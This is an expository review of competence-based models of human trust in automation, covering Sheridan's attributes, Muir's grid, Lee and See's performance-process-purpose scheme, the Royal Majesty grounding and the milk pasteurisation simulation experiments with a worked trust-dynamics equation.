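# Competence-based models of trust in automation: reliability, robustness, capability and predictability, and what they leave out

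## What trust in a machine means, and why performance seemed to explain it

Trust in automation is a topic in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of the research, defines automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. An autopilot and a boiler's pressure controller are both examples. From the 1980s, researchers tried to explain why people trust some of these systems and reject others, mainly by looking at how well the systems did their jobs. Their models rest on competence, which covers reliability (how often a system gets a task right), predictability (how well a person can foresee what it will do), capability (how much it can do) and robustness (how well it holds up when conditions change).

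### Supervisory control and its two failures

Before computers arrived, the operator of an industrial boiler stood near it. One such worker, whom Lee and See quote from the social scientist Shoshana Zuboff's research on the computerisation of work, used to judge the boiler by its sounds and the colour of the fire, and said of the new control room, "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells." Now an automatic controller adjusts the fuel and air while the operator watches a screen. If a pressure reading starts to drift, the controller may already be correcting it, or a sensor may have failed and the controller may be acting on a false reading. The operator can wait or switch to manual, and either choice may turn out badly.

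Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. A person sets the targets, watches the controller do the moment-to-moment work, and steps in when something looks wrong. Bainbridge (1983) found it ironic that designers may regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient, yet expect the same operator to take over in abnormal conditions. The operator can have little to do the rest of the time. Zuboff (1981), in *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work*, gave the example of an airline pilot who monitors the computer controls that make all the flight decisions and has nothing to do on a good flight. A supervisor cannot check everything the system does, and Lee and See argue that trust guides people's use of a system that is too complex for them to understand completely, in situations that no procedure covers.

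Trust became a research subject because people sometimes relied on automation too much and sometimes neglected or underused it. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named these failures misuse and disuse.

Lee and See's examples of misuse include pilots who left the autopilot in control while it crashed their Airbus A320, and the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which sailed from Bermuda for Boston in June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the US Coast Guard, reports that the antenna cable of the ship's GPS receiver separated about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading alone. The autopilot's makers had not programmed it to detect the change, so it stopped correcting for wind and current.

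The investigators' full report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), describes a slight warning, consisting of a series of chirps lasting one second in all and two short codes on a small display. Every watch officer later testified that he had not seen the codes. On the second evening, the officer on watch failed to sight a buoy that marked the route, but told the master that he had seen it because the GPS showed the ship on track. Lookouts reported red lights where there should have been none, then blue and white water ahead. He acknowledged the reports but did nothing. The ship ran aground near Nantucket, 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Lee and See say that it had drifted for 24 hours, but the investigators' times imply more than 30 hours on dead reckoning.

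The National Transportation Safety Board listed overreliance first among the probable causes, which also included poor training and a bridge console that did not show the change of mode. Nobody had measured the officers' trust, so its part in the accident is inferred from what they did and said. The investigators suggested that the GPS had proved so reliable that the officers may have thought a second source of position unnecessary, although they had one on board, a land-based radio system called Loran-C. This explanation is still plausible, and it is awkward for the view that good performance produces the right amount of trust.

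Lee and See illustrate disuse with paper mills, where Zuboff found that operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. *I wouldn't bank on IT*, a review of her 1988 book, describes a "crisis of trust" in which workers did not know what the symbols on the screen really meant or what pressing a button did. Some workers in the same workplaces had the opposite reaction. The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers* mentions workers who depended on a machine they did not trust, and others who learned to rely on the computer completely.

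Rejecting a controller is a failure only if the controller is good. Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, which often occur because designers ignore how rare the fault is when they set the alarm's sensitivity. Suppose a fault is present at one check in 10,000, and an alarm catches 99 per cent of faults but also sounds at 1 per cent of checks where there is no fault. In a million checks, it will sound for 99 of the 100 real faults and about 10,000 times when there is no fault, so roughly one alarm in a hundred is genuine. An operator who stops responding has correctly learned that the alarm is usually false, but will also miss the 99 real faults it detects.

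### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine. They distinguish trust from reliance, which is the behaviour of leaving the task to the system. To do this, they use a scheme from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

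The boiler operator might believe that the controller has held the pressure well all month, trust it for that reason, and intend to use it tonight. Then several things go wrong at once during start-up, and the operator runs the boiler by hand because there isn't a spare minute to engage the controller. A researcher who measured trust by minutes of automatic running would wrongly record low trust. Trust and use also differ when the effort of setting up the automation outweighs the benefit.

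People also rely on machines they do not trust. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, note that many developers distrust the accuracy of AI assistants and adopt them anyway. They object that software engineering researchers often treat the rate at which developers accept generated code as a measure of trust. Time pressure, the task or the consequences of a mistake can change that rate without changing what the developer thinks of the assistant.

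A system's trustworthiness consists of the properties that would justify trusting it, whether or not anyone perceives them. After its cable separated, the GPS on the *Royal Majesty* was no longer a trustworthy guide to the ship's position, but the officers trusted it as before. Baltes and colleagues also report a distinction from philosophy between trust that matches the facts and trust that rests on good evidence. Someone misled by forged performance reports, for example, may have good reason to trust a bad system.

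### Calibration

Human-factors researchers use "calibration" to mean the correspondence between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. Overtrust may lead to misuse and distrust to disuse, but not in every case, because trust alone does not determine whether a person relies on the system.

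Lee and See add two finer measures, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how far differences in capability show up as differences in trust. If one controller handles 60 per cent of disturbances and another 95 per cent, and an operator rates them at 75 and 80 out of 100, the resolution is poor. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. An operator with high functional specificity might trust the pressure control but not the start-up sequence. High temporal specificity means that trust follows changes in the system's capability as they happen. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* lacked it, because their trust matched the system's long record rather than its state that night.

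Lee and See draw calibration as a graph with trust on the vertical axis and automation capability on the horizontal axis, where they add the word "trustworthiness" in brackets. Good calibration lies on the diagonal, which implies that a system deserves as much trust as it has capability. That seems right for a boiler controller, but it would be a strange standard for people, because a financial adviser who means to rob a client deserves less trust the more capable he is.

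### Three accounts of trust between people

Models of trust in machines borrowed from theories of trust between people, all of which recognized that an adviser could be dishonest. In 1983 the sociologist Bernard Barber distinguished two expectations, either of which a person can meet without meeting the other. The first is of "technically competent role performance", as when a patient expects a surgeon to know how to operate. The second is of fiduciary responsibility, the expectation that some people have a moral duty to put another's interests above their own, as when the patient expects the surgeon not to recommend an operation merely for the fee.

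John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna (1985) studied close relationships and described the basis of trust as changing over time. Trust rests at first on predictability, or how well one partner can anticipate what the other will do. It then rests on dependability, which Lee and See explain as consistency of behaviour and compare to integrity. In a mature relationship it rests on faith, a general judgement that one can rely on the other person. The vocabulary was loose from the start. Lee and See call Rempel's first stage predictability in their discussion and reliability in their summary table, though the two differ, since a machine can be unreliable in a predictable way.

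The third account comes from research on organisations. Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. In the scheme of beliefs, attitudes and intentions, this makes trust an intention, a step closer to behaviour than Lee and See place it. They named three grounds for trust: the other party's ability (the skills that matter in the domain), integrity (adherence to principles the trusting person accepts) and benevolence (goodwill towards that person).

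Each account includes motives: Barber lists fiduciary responsibility, Rempel and his colleagues list faith, and Mayer and his colleagues list benevolence. Skill and predictability mean almost the same thing when applied to a boiler controller, but it is much less clear what benevolence would mean. The psychologist Bonnie Muir nevertheless built her model of trust in machines from Barber's and Rempel's terms. Lee and See later sorted all such terms under performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it).

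### The competence thesis

The claim that competence explains trust in machines has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that performance is the main cause of people's trust in automation, though other things may matter too. The strong form is that once we know how well a person thinks a system performs, nothing else about the system helps predict that person's trust in it.

In symbols, let T be a person's trust, P the system's performance as that person perceives it, and X any other feature of the system, such as its inner workings or the purpose of its makers. The strong thesis is then

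E[T | P, X] = E[T | P]

or, in words, the trust one should expect given both P and X is the same as the trust one should expect given P alone. The weak thesis requires only that differences in P account for more of the variation in trust than differences in X do.

The strong thesis is harder to refute than it looks. A respected maker's name on the controller might well raise an operator's trust, but if it does so by leading the operator to expect better control, it works through P and the thesis survives. A test has to hold perceived performance fixed and vary something else. The thesis also allows for differences between people, because it concerns only features of the system. People do differ, sometimes in unexpected ways. In a study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) that Lee and See cite, people with a strong general tendency to trust automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures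 when its reliability was constant, compared with 18.7 per cent for people with a weak tendency.

The strong thesis also becomes true by definition if performance is defined too broadly. Lee and See describe performance partly as the ability to achieve the operator's goals. If any failure to serve those goals counts as bad performance, then a system that skilfully pursues the wrong end is a poor performer, and no evidence about motives could count against the thesis. The thesis can be tested only if performance means success at the task the system has been set.

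Lee and See do not hold the strong form, because their model includes process and purpose alongside performance. The weak form has direct experimental support. In *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), Muir and Neville Moray reported that operators of a simulated plant based their trust ratings mainly on how competent they thought the automation was.

The thesis appealed because a typical industrial controller of the period had a fixed function, such as holding a flow at the value the operator had chosen. Operator and designer agreed on that function, so the remaining doubt was about how well the controller would perform it.

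Researchers could also measure and control performance. According to Lee and See, most studies of trust in automation used microworlds, simplified versions of real systems that keep the essential elements. In a microworld, an experimenter can add a fixed error to a pump's output, ask the operator for a trust rating, and plot trust against error. Experimenters had no comparable way to vary a pump's loyalty. Being able to manipulate performance was useful for science, but it also biased the evidence, because experimenters can detect the effects only of factors they vary. A defender of the competence view can reply that the experimenters varied what varied in real plants, where controllers did break down but did not turn against their operators.

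The most basic reason performance seemed to explain trust was that the machines had no motives of their own. Lee and See write that "automation lacks intentionality", and they see this as a fundamental difficulty in applying theories of trust between people to machines, because loyalty and benevolence are so central to those theories. If a controller can't wish its operator well or ill, the parts of those theories that concern motive don't apply to it, and what remains is mostly competence.

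This is a strong argument about trustworthiness, but trust is an attitude that depends on what people take the machine to be. Lee and See acknowledge that automation embodies its designers' intentions, and that people may attribute motives to it as it becomes more sophisticated and takes on human characteristics such as speech. To get from machines without motives to the strong thesis, one must also assume, as was easy to do for a pump controller in 1985, that people see no motives in the machine or in the designers behind it, or that seeing such motives does not affect their trust.

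## The first models: Sheridan, Muir, and Lee and See

### Sheridan's seven attributes

In 1988 Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed seven attributes relevant to trust in military command and control systems. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, restated them with brief definitions and suggested that they apply to automation in general. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) had listed the same seven names in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, so the list seems not to have changed, though hindsight may have influenced his 2019 definitions.

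Statistical reliability is freedom from error. Usefulness is the ability to do what matters most, for instance in trading benefits against costs. A boiler controller that always holds its target pressure but wastes fuel is reliable without being especially useful. Robustness is the ability to cope with variations of the task, such as wetter fuel or a sudden demand for steam. Understandability means that the system shows how and why it is acting as it is, and explication of intent means that it shows what it will do next. Familiarity is the user's past experience with the system. Dependence is how much the user relies on the system compared with other ways of doing the job.

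In Sheridan's scheme, familiarity and dependence are attributes of the user's trust, and the other five are properties that make the machine trustworthy. He calls all seven objective because researchers could in principle measure them. The two user attributes fit the concept of trust least well. An operator whose plant has no manual controls depends completely on the automatic ones, whether or not he trusts them, so dependence is closer to reliance than to trust. Jian and colleagues asked seven graduate students of linguistics or English which of 138 words had to do with trust, and the students rated familiarity as unrelated. The researchers kept it anyway, for continuity with earlier questionnaires.

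Sheridan does not rank the attributes, because he thinks their importance depends entirely on the setting. For the mechanism that drops control rods into a nuclear reactor in an emergency, he considers reliability critical and almost everything else irrelevant, since no operator intervenes. But someone who cannot work out how to use a coffee maker may return it for lack of understandability, although that is a reason not to use the machine and not necessarily to distrust it.

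Sheridan's "explication of intent" covers only a system's next action, not its motive. The autopilot on the *Royal Majesty* could have fully met this criterion by announcing every change of heading in advance, even while steering by a position that was miles off.

### Muir's grid

Bonnie Muir's model, which she set out in 1987 and 1994, gives motives a more visible place. She made a grid with Barber's expectations in the rows and Rempel's three bases of trust in the columns. Besides competence and fiduciary responsibility, Barber had described a more general expectation that he called persistence: that the laws of nature will go on holding, that human life will continue, and that people will broadly behave decently. Muir extended the part about decency to computers. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, reproduces the whole grid. Without the rows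 on physical and biological laws, it comes to this:

| Expectation | Predictability of acts | Dependability of dispositions | Faith in motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence of the moral order | People and computers act decently | They are decent by nature | They will go on being decent |
| Technical competence | The machine's behaviour is predictable | It has a dependable nature | It will go on being dependable |
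| Fiduciary responsibility | Its behaviour is consistently responsible | It has a responsible nature | It will go on being responsible |

Muir also divided competence into three kinds, using the engineer Jens Rasmussen's distinction between behaviour based on skill, rules and knowledge. In a boiler house, holding a steady pressure takes skill, getting through a standard start-up takes rules, and diagnosing a fault nobody has seen before takes knowledge of how the plant works. An operator might reasonably expect a controller to have the skill and the rules but not the knowledge.

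Muir expected trust in an unfamiliar machine to grow in the order of the columns, from predictability to dependability to faith, as Rempel and his colleagues had proposed for couples. Predictability is the perceived consistency of the machine's actions in a given situation, which a boiler operator can judge after a few days of watching the controller respond to the same disturbance. Dependability concerns the machine as a whole and takes longer to judge, because the operator needs to have seen how the controller handles situations in which something is at risk. Faith is the expectation that the machine will perform in situations its past behaviour does not cover, such as a switch to a fuel that the plant has never burned.

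This order is logical. People have to see some of a machine's acts before they can generalise about its dispositions, and it would be reckless to extend confidence beyond the evidence without having any. But people may not follow this logic with machines, which usually arrive with a manual and a sales pitch, and Muir's own experiments with Neville Moray found roughly the reverse order.

Lee and See cite Muir's 1987 paper as one source of the idea of calibration. Jieun Lee reports that, in Muir's account, trust may begin when a machine produces the outcomes the operator expected, so an operator would calibrate trust by comparing expectations with results. That comparison gets harder from left to right across the grid. The operator can check predictability against a month of pressure readings. Checking dependability requires a range of conditions, some of which may come up once a year. Nobody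 can check faith in advance, because it concerns cases that are not in the record. If trust matures in Muir's order, the most experienced operators have the kind of trust that is hardest to calibrate. This description fits the officers of the *Royal Majesty* fairly well.

Muir and Moray later turned the scheme into something they could measure. Jian and colleagues describe the result as an additive model with six components. Written out, with a weight w for each component, an additive model would be

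trust = w₁ × predictability + w₂ × dependability + w₃ × faith + w₄ × competence + w₅ × responsibility + w₆ × reliability

If the components are added together, a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. This is harmless when a machine is slightly less reliable but more predictable. The result is odd for responsibility, because the financial adviser who means to rob his client would still get a fairly high total if he were skilled enough.

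### Performance, process and purpose

In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray gave the bases of trust in automation the names they have now: performance, process and purpose. According to Jieun Lee, they drew on Muir's framework, although their paper came out before Muir's 1994 article.

In Lee and See's model, performance is what the automation does, including its past record, reliability, predictability and ability. Process is how it works, including whether its algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the operator's goals. Purpose is why the designers built it, including how far people's use of it matches what the designers intended. For a boiler controller, performance information might be a month's pressure chart. Process information might be a diagram showing that the controller compares two sensors before it adjusts the air supply, and purpose information might be a note in the manual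 that the makers designed it for steady loads on natural gas.

Older terms fit under these headings as follows:

| Account | Performance | Process | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barber | Competence | Persistence | Fiduciary responsibility |
| Rempel and colleagues | Reliability | Dependability | Faith |
| Mayer and colleagues | Ability | Integrity | Benevolence |
| Zuboff | Trial-and-error experience | Understanding | Leap of faith |

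Lee and See also match Sheridan's robustness with performance and his understandability with process. Some of their matches are loose. Barber's persistence, the confidence that the natural and moral order will hold, has little to do with how a particular machine works. Lee and See include predictability in their own definition of performance, but they put it under process when they sort the terms of a writer from 1967.

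Lee and See's full table covers 14 accounts, nearly all of them about trust between people. By their classification, 13 of the accounts include performance, 13 include purpose, and only nine include process. The accounts these models drew on therefore included motive as often as skill.

People can also infer one kind of information from another. If the boiler controller holds the pressure steady even when one sensor drifts, the operator may infer that it checks its sensors against each other (process), and then that its makers cared about safety (purpose). Operators can also start from purpose. An operator who reads that the makers designed the controller for steady loads can guess that it averages its readings over several minutes, and therefore that it will respond late to a sudden demand for steam.

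Lee and See say that trust suffers when such inferences conflict with each other or with what the person observes. They cite John Gabarro (1978), who found that trust in managers was particularly damaged when their actions did not match the intentions they conveyed. Similarly, an organisation that enforces procedures that demonstrate reliability may fail to win trust if people are really concerned about its values.

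These inferences allowed Lee and See to keep Muir's three bases while dropping her account of when each one develops. They treat the bases as levels of abstraction, from what a machine does to what it is for, and argue that people start from whichever level they have information about. A new machine has no record, but it often comes with a clear statement of purpose. In one study they cite, people thought a television set that showed only news provided better content than a general-purpose set. Members of temporary teams similarly have to trust each other before anyone has built up a record.

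Lee and See also argue that trust is fragile if it has only one basis. Two operators might both trust the boiler controller, one solely because it has worked for a year, the other also because she knows how it works and what it is for. If the pressure swings wildly one night, the first operator's only basis for trust is weakened, because the controller's record now includes a failure. The second operator can trace the swing to a failed sensor, replace it, and keep most of her trust, because the fault gives her no reason to doubt the rest of the design.

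The research behind this argument is mostly about people. Rempel and his colleagues held that trust based on understanding someone's motives is less fragile than trust based only on reliable behaviour. Lee and See suggest that the same difference helps explain why trust in automation sometimes survives faults and sometimes collapses. This is reasonable, but stable trust can still be badly calibrated. If the pressure had swung because of a basic design flaw, the first operator's fragile trust would have served him better.

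### Were the models about competence?

Judging by their vocabulary, none of these models is purely about competence. Sheridan includes explication of intent, and Muir gives responsibility its own row alongside competence. Lee and See's notion of purpose includes whether the trusted party has a motive to lie.

The heading of Muir's last column is "faith in motives", but every cell beneath it contains a forecast that some good quality will continue. According to Cui, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale*, Muir and Moray defined faith as the operator's belief that the system will be able to cope with other states in the future, which is a belief about robustness. A gambler can have complete faith, in this sense, that a slot machine will keep working through a heatwave or a change of coins without believing that it has good intentions towards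 him.

Sheridan went further in the same direction when he compared his list with Muir and Moray's six terms. He treats competence as almost a synonym for robustness, and predictability as akin to understandability. He writes that faith comes partly from familiarity and partly from knowing the automation's intent, and that familiarity and dependence lead the user to see the automation as responsible. On this account, users can come to see a machine as responsible regardless of whose interests it serves. Sheridan concedes that one can always argue that the terms do not quite correspond. He went on to propose separate moral attributes for more intelligent machines, which suggests that he did not think his original seven attributes covered them.

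There is a good case for the translation. A pump controller has no goodwill, so a researcher who borrows a theory of trust between people has to drop its term for goodwill or replace it with the closest property a controller can have. A friend's goodwill is useful in practice because the friend will still help when circumstances change, and a controller that still works when circumstances change offers much the same benefit.

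Lee and See's "purpose" concerns the controller's makers and covers two things. One is scope, or whether people are using the automation for what its designers intended. The other is benevolence, or whether those behind it are well disposed towards the user. Suppose the controller's maker also sells fuel and has set it to burn slightly more than necessary. An operator who follows the manual exactly is using the controller within its scope, and it keeps the pressure perfect, but the maker has not been benevolent. Lee and See's explanation of how purpose supports trust deals mainly with scope. They write that if designers communicate their intent, operators will tend to trust the automation to achieve the goals it was designed to achieve. The fuel seller's controller does achieve those goals, but one of them is to sell more fuel, which serves the maker and not the user.

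Lewis, Sycara and Walker (2018), in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, give a logical reason why the models had to include more than performance. Researchers introduced trust as a variable between a machine's performance and how much people use it. If trust depended only on performance, they could predict use from performance alone, so measuring trust improves the prediction only if something else also affects it. Lewis and colleagues find models with process and purpose plausible, but note that the support for factors other than performance has typically been limited to correlations between questionnaire answers and use of the automation. Such correlations are weak evidence of cause, because someone who uses a machine happily may also think well of its makers.

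Later researchers narrowed the models further. Lewis and colleagues report that most research on trust in automation has examined how reliability relates to use, often without measuring trust at all. Their summary of Lee and See defines purpose as a person's knowledge of what the automation is supposed to do, and omits benevolence. Some of the questionnaires that Cui and colleagues review also narrow purpose. One from 2014 treats it as the operator's knowledge of what the system is supposed to do. Another, from 2017, measures it with questions about faith, meaning confidence in the system's future ability, even in situations it has not yet encountered. A broader reading was still available, and a third questionnaire, by Moritz Körber (2019), measures purpose as the "intention of developers".

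Users may also not separate the three bases as neatly as the theory does. Cui and colleagues wrote questions about all three and put them to Chinese consumers. The answers fell into three groups for products people had used, in line with Lee and See, but only two for products they had not used. Perhaps people need experience with a machine before they can distinguish how well it works from what it is for. But the products also differed. In one phase of the study, people without experience answered about self-driving systems that were not yet on sale, while people with experience answered about navigation on their phones.

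Jian and colleagues had tried to avoid theory, because they thought existing questionnaires reflected each researcher's own idea of trust. They asked 120 students to rate how closely 96 words were related to trust or distrust. Some students rated the words for trust in people, some for trust in automated systems and some for trust in general, and the important words were similar in all three cases. The researchers then built a 12-item scale for automation, and Lewis and colleagues judge that its items roughly correspond to benevolence, integrity and ability. Starting from ordinary language therefore brought motive back into the measure of trust. However, the ratings are evidence about what the word "trust" means to students, and someone who knows that trust normally involves goodwill might still judge a pump only by whether it works.

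"Competence-based" is therefore a fair description of how the early researchers interpreted intention when they applied it to machines, but a poor description of what they thought trust consisted of. It fits their experiments best. Muir and Moray told their operators in writing what the automation in a simulated plant was for, and the operators began with a high level of trust in its purpose. The experimenters then varied how well the pumps worked without changing their purpose.

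## The pasteurisation plant experiments

Muir and Moray's experiments used a computer simulation of a milk pasteurisation plant. John Lee and Neville Moray also used a version of it to measure how trust rises and falls from one trial to the next. Much of the early evidence that performance governs trust in automation comes from this one simulation.

### How the plant worked

Jieun Lee rebuilt the plant for her thesis, following Muir and Moray's design. Raw milk enters a main vat. A pump moves it to a heater, where steam warms it, and a three-way valve directs it according to its temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counts as pasteurised and flows to an output vat. Hotter milk has burned and goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the main vat. The operator must pasteurise as much milk as possible without letting the main vat run empty, because an empty vat shuts the plant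 down.

The operator sets the flow and temperature of the steam by hand, but can run the pump manually or automatically. In manual mode the operator types a target flow, and in automatic mode the pump matches its flow to the rate at which milk enters the plant. Faster pumping gives the milk less time in the heater, so a pump that delivers the wrong flow can also leave the milk at the wrong temperature. Lee and Moray's version let operators automate more of the plant. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), it had two pumps and a heater, and the operator could run each of them manually or automatically.

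Jieun Lee's operators used three kinds of pump. One delivered exactly the flow they requested, one delivered 10 per cent more (a constant error), and one varied at random around the target with a standard deviation of 2 per cent (a variable error). Her displays also came in three kinds, which reported the flow accurately, read 10 per cent too high, or fluctuated at random. She paired every pump with every display, which made nine conditions. When both had constant errors, an operator who asked for 100 units received 110 and saw 121 on the screen.

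After each run, the operators answered questions about the pump by marking a 100-millimetre line that ran from "not at all" to "extremely high". One question was about their overall trust in the pump. Others were about competence, predictability, dependability, responsibility and faith, the terms of Muir's model.

The experiments had few participants, each of whom gave a lot of time. Jieun Lee recruited 12 male students with an average age of 22. She calls this an enlarged sample, so Muir and Moray must have had fewer. Each student trained for at least eight sessions, until he could keep his score above 80 per cent for four runs in a row, and then operated the plant for 36 experimental runs. Lee dropped the data from three students who let the main vat run dry. Her results come from 324 runs by nine people, which is enough data to study each person closely but too small a sample to generalise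 from with confidence.

### Small errors, spreading distrust

Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence in the automation significantly lowered trust, even when it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. If a pump always delivers 10 per cent too much, for example, an operator who wants 100 units can ask for 91, and the plant will produce as much milk as before. An operator who cared only about output would have no reason to trust the pump less.

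This result rules out a crude version of the competence view, in which trust depends only on the outcomes a machine produces. It fits fairly well with a better version, in which an error that does no harm today is still evidence of how the pump might behave when an error would matter. It is sensible for an operator to take that evidence into account, but a harmless quirk may then lead people to reject a useful machine.

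Distrust also spread between functions of the same component. When operators came to distrust one function, they trusted another function of that component less, but their distrust did not spread to an independent component in the same plant or to other systems. For example, an operator who notices an error in the pump's display might begin to doubt the pump's control of the flow but still trust the three-way valve. In Lee and See's terms, the operators' trust had good functional specificity between components and poor specificity within them. Letting distrust spread within a component is reasonable if its functions share the same wiring, but less reasonable if the display has its own sensor.

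Jieun Lee based her hypotheses on Muir and Moray's findings and expected a variable error to reduce trust more than a constant one, because operators can recognise and anticipate a constant error. Her data did not support this. Averaged over the three displays, trust in the pump was 80.3 out of 100 with no control error, 76.3 with the constant error and 80.3 with the variable error, and the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison was hardly fair, however, because the constant error was 10 per cent and the variable one typically about 2 per cent. The plant's score was also lower with the constant error (90.8 against 95.1). The pump's small variations around the correct value may have given operators little reason to trust it less.

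Muir and Moray also found that competence predicted overall trust better than responsibility did. But the questions about the two were fairly similar, so the result is not direct evidence for the competence thesis, as a comparison of skill with good faith would be. In Jieun Lee's questionnaire, which she adapted from theirs, operators rate competence by how far the pump performs its function properly and produces the requested flow. They rate responsibility by how far it performs the task it was designed to do and maintains the volume of milk in the system. An operator could answer all of these questions by watching the gauges. None of them addresses the worry of Barber's patient that the surgeon wants to operate for the fee.

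Jieun Lee's study found the opposite. Participants' ratings of responsibility accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in overall trust, and their ratings of competence for 62 per cent. Responsibility was the better predictor in eight of the nine conditions. It is much more likely that both sets of questions measured the same thing than that Japanese students in the 2010s cared more about a pump's responsibility than its competence. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.79 (a correlation of 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect step), and in two of the conditions they were so closely related that the analysis could not properly separate their effects. So we cannot tell from either study whether people weigh a machine's loyalty against its competence.

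### Did faith come first?

Muir had predicted that trust would depend first on predictability, then on dependability, and finally on faith. To test this, she and Moray collected the operators' ratings at several stages of their experience and checked which of the three qualities best predicted overall trust at each stage. Jieun Lee reports that they found the reverse order, with faith the best predictor at first, then dependability, and predictability only at the end.

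Lee and See explain the reversal by noting that the operators had read what the automation was for before they saw it run, so their trust began with purpose. If they are right, trust does not develop in a natural order, and operators who had not read about the automation first might well develop trust in the order Muir expected.

Another possible explanation is that the ratings of faith and overall trust agreed at first because operators had little evidence and guessed at both. The question about faith was how well the pump would cope with other states of the system in the future. Someone who has barely used the pump will have to guess at both answers, and an optimistic person will guess high each time. The ratings would then agree even if the operator had no view about what the pump was for.

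Jieun Lee and her colleagues predicted in *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, a short outline of their planned study, that the reversed order would appear again, but it did not. The table gives the percentage of the variation in overall trust that each rating accounted for in Lee's first experiment.

| Stage | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use of the automatic pump | 42 | 90 | 45 |
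| First training session | 83 | 92 | 69 |
| Last training session | 42 | 86 | 26 |
| Experimental session without errors | 69 | 90 | 52 |

Dependability was the best predictor at every stage. These operators had also begun with a detailed manual, so they had information about the plant's purpose before they had any experience of it. By Lee and See's explanation, faith should have been the best predictor here too, but it was much weaker than dependability.

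The new result comes from nine people, too few to distinguish 92 per cent from 83 per cent with any confidence. Also, operators rated dependability by judging how far they could count on the pump to do its job, which is close to rating how far they trusted it. If two questions mean nearly the same thing, the answer to each will predict the answer to the other, whatever the operator's trust is based on.

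Jieun Lee ran two more experiments. In a driving simulator, where people supervised a partly automated car, dependability again best explained their initial trust. She then used the milk plant again with engineering students, this time with women as well as men. Dependability best explained trust at most stages, but faith did so when participants felt that they understood how all the subsystems worked, which is a little closer to the order that Muir had predicted. Long, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, described the group's earlier work as a failure to replicate Muir and Moray's order and called for further replication attempts.

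The dispute matters less for the competence thesis than it might seem, because all three questions ask for a forecast of the pump's performance.

### The trust transfer function

In their 1992 experiment, Lee and Moray studied how trust changes over time. They borrowed the idea of a transfer function from engineering, where it describes how a system's output responds to its inputs, such as how a room's temperature responds when someone turns up the heating. They treated the operator's trust as the output, and the plant's performance and faults as the inputs. They used regression to find out what changed trust, then time-series analysis to describe how the effects developed from trial to trial.

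Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, an Air Force report that adapted the work for fighter cockpits, give the equation with its coefficients:

T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + (0.740 × 0.400) F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − (0.062 × 0.210) P(t−1)

T is trust on a scale from 1 to 10, t is the current trial and t−1 is the one before. P is performance, as a percentage of the best possible. F is the size of the fault, or how far the pump's flow departed from the flow the operator had set. Lee and Moray used faults that averaged 15, 20, 30 and 35 per cent, and coded them as 1, 2, 3 and 4. The equation above leaves out the term for random variation that a complete statistical model has.

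The first term carries 57 per cent of the previous level of trust into the next trial. The second subtracts 0.74 points for each step in the code on the trial when the fault occurs. The third adds back 0.296 points per step on the trial after the fault. The fourth adds 0.062 points for each percentage point of performance. The last subtracts about 0.013 points for each percentage point of performance on the trial before, so that the equation doesn't count the same good performance at full weight twice.

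This example applies the equation to a single fault, using the published coefficients but invented values for the performance and the fault. Suppose the plant has run without faults at 70 per cent of its best performance for long enough that trust has settled at 7.97. A pump then develops a 35 per cent fault (code 4) for one trial, and performance drops to 60 per cent before returning to normal.

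| Trial | Fault code | Performance | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 0 | 70 | 7.97 |
| 1 | 4 | 60 | 4.39 |
| 2 | 0 | 70 | 7.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 70 | 7.56 |
| 4 | 0 | 70 | 7.74 |
| 5 | 0 | 70 | 7.84 |

For the first trial, the equation gives 0.570 × 7.97 − 0.740 × 4 + 0.062 × 60 − 0.013 × 70 = 4.39. Trust has fallen by 3.58 points, of which the lost production accounts for only 0.62 and the fault itself for 2.96. In general, one step in the fault code lowers trust as much as a 12-percentage-point fall in performance. This agrees with Muir and Moray's finding about harmless errors, because in the equation a fault lowers trust even if performance does not change.

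Trust regains about four-fifths of its loss by the second trial, and the remaining gap then shrinks by 43 per cent with each trial. The third term accounts for much of this recovery. Without it, trust on the second trial would be 6.06 instead of 7.25. One reading is that operators are somewhat reassured simply because the fault has cleared.

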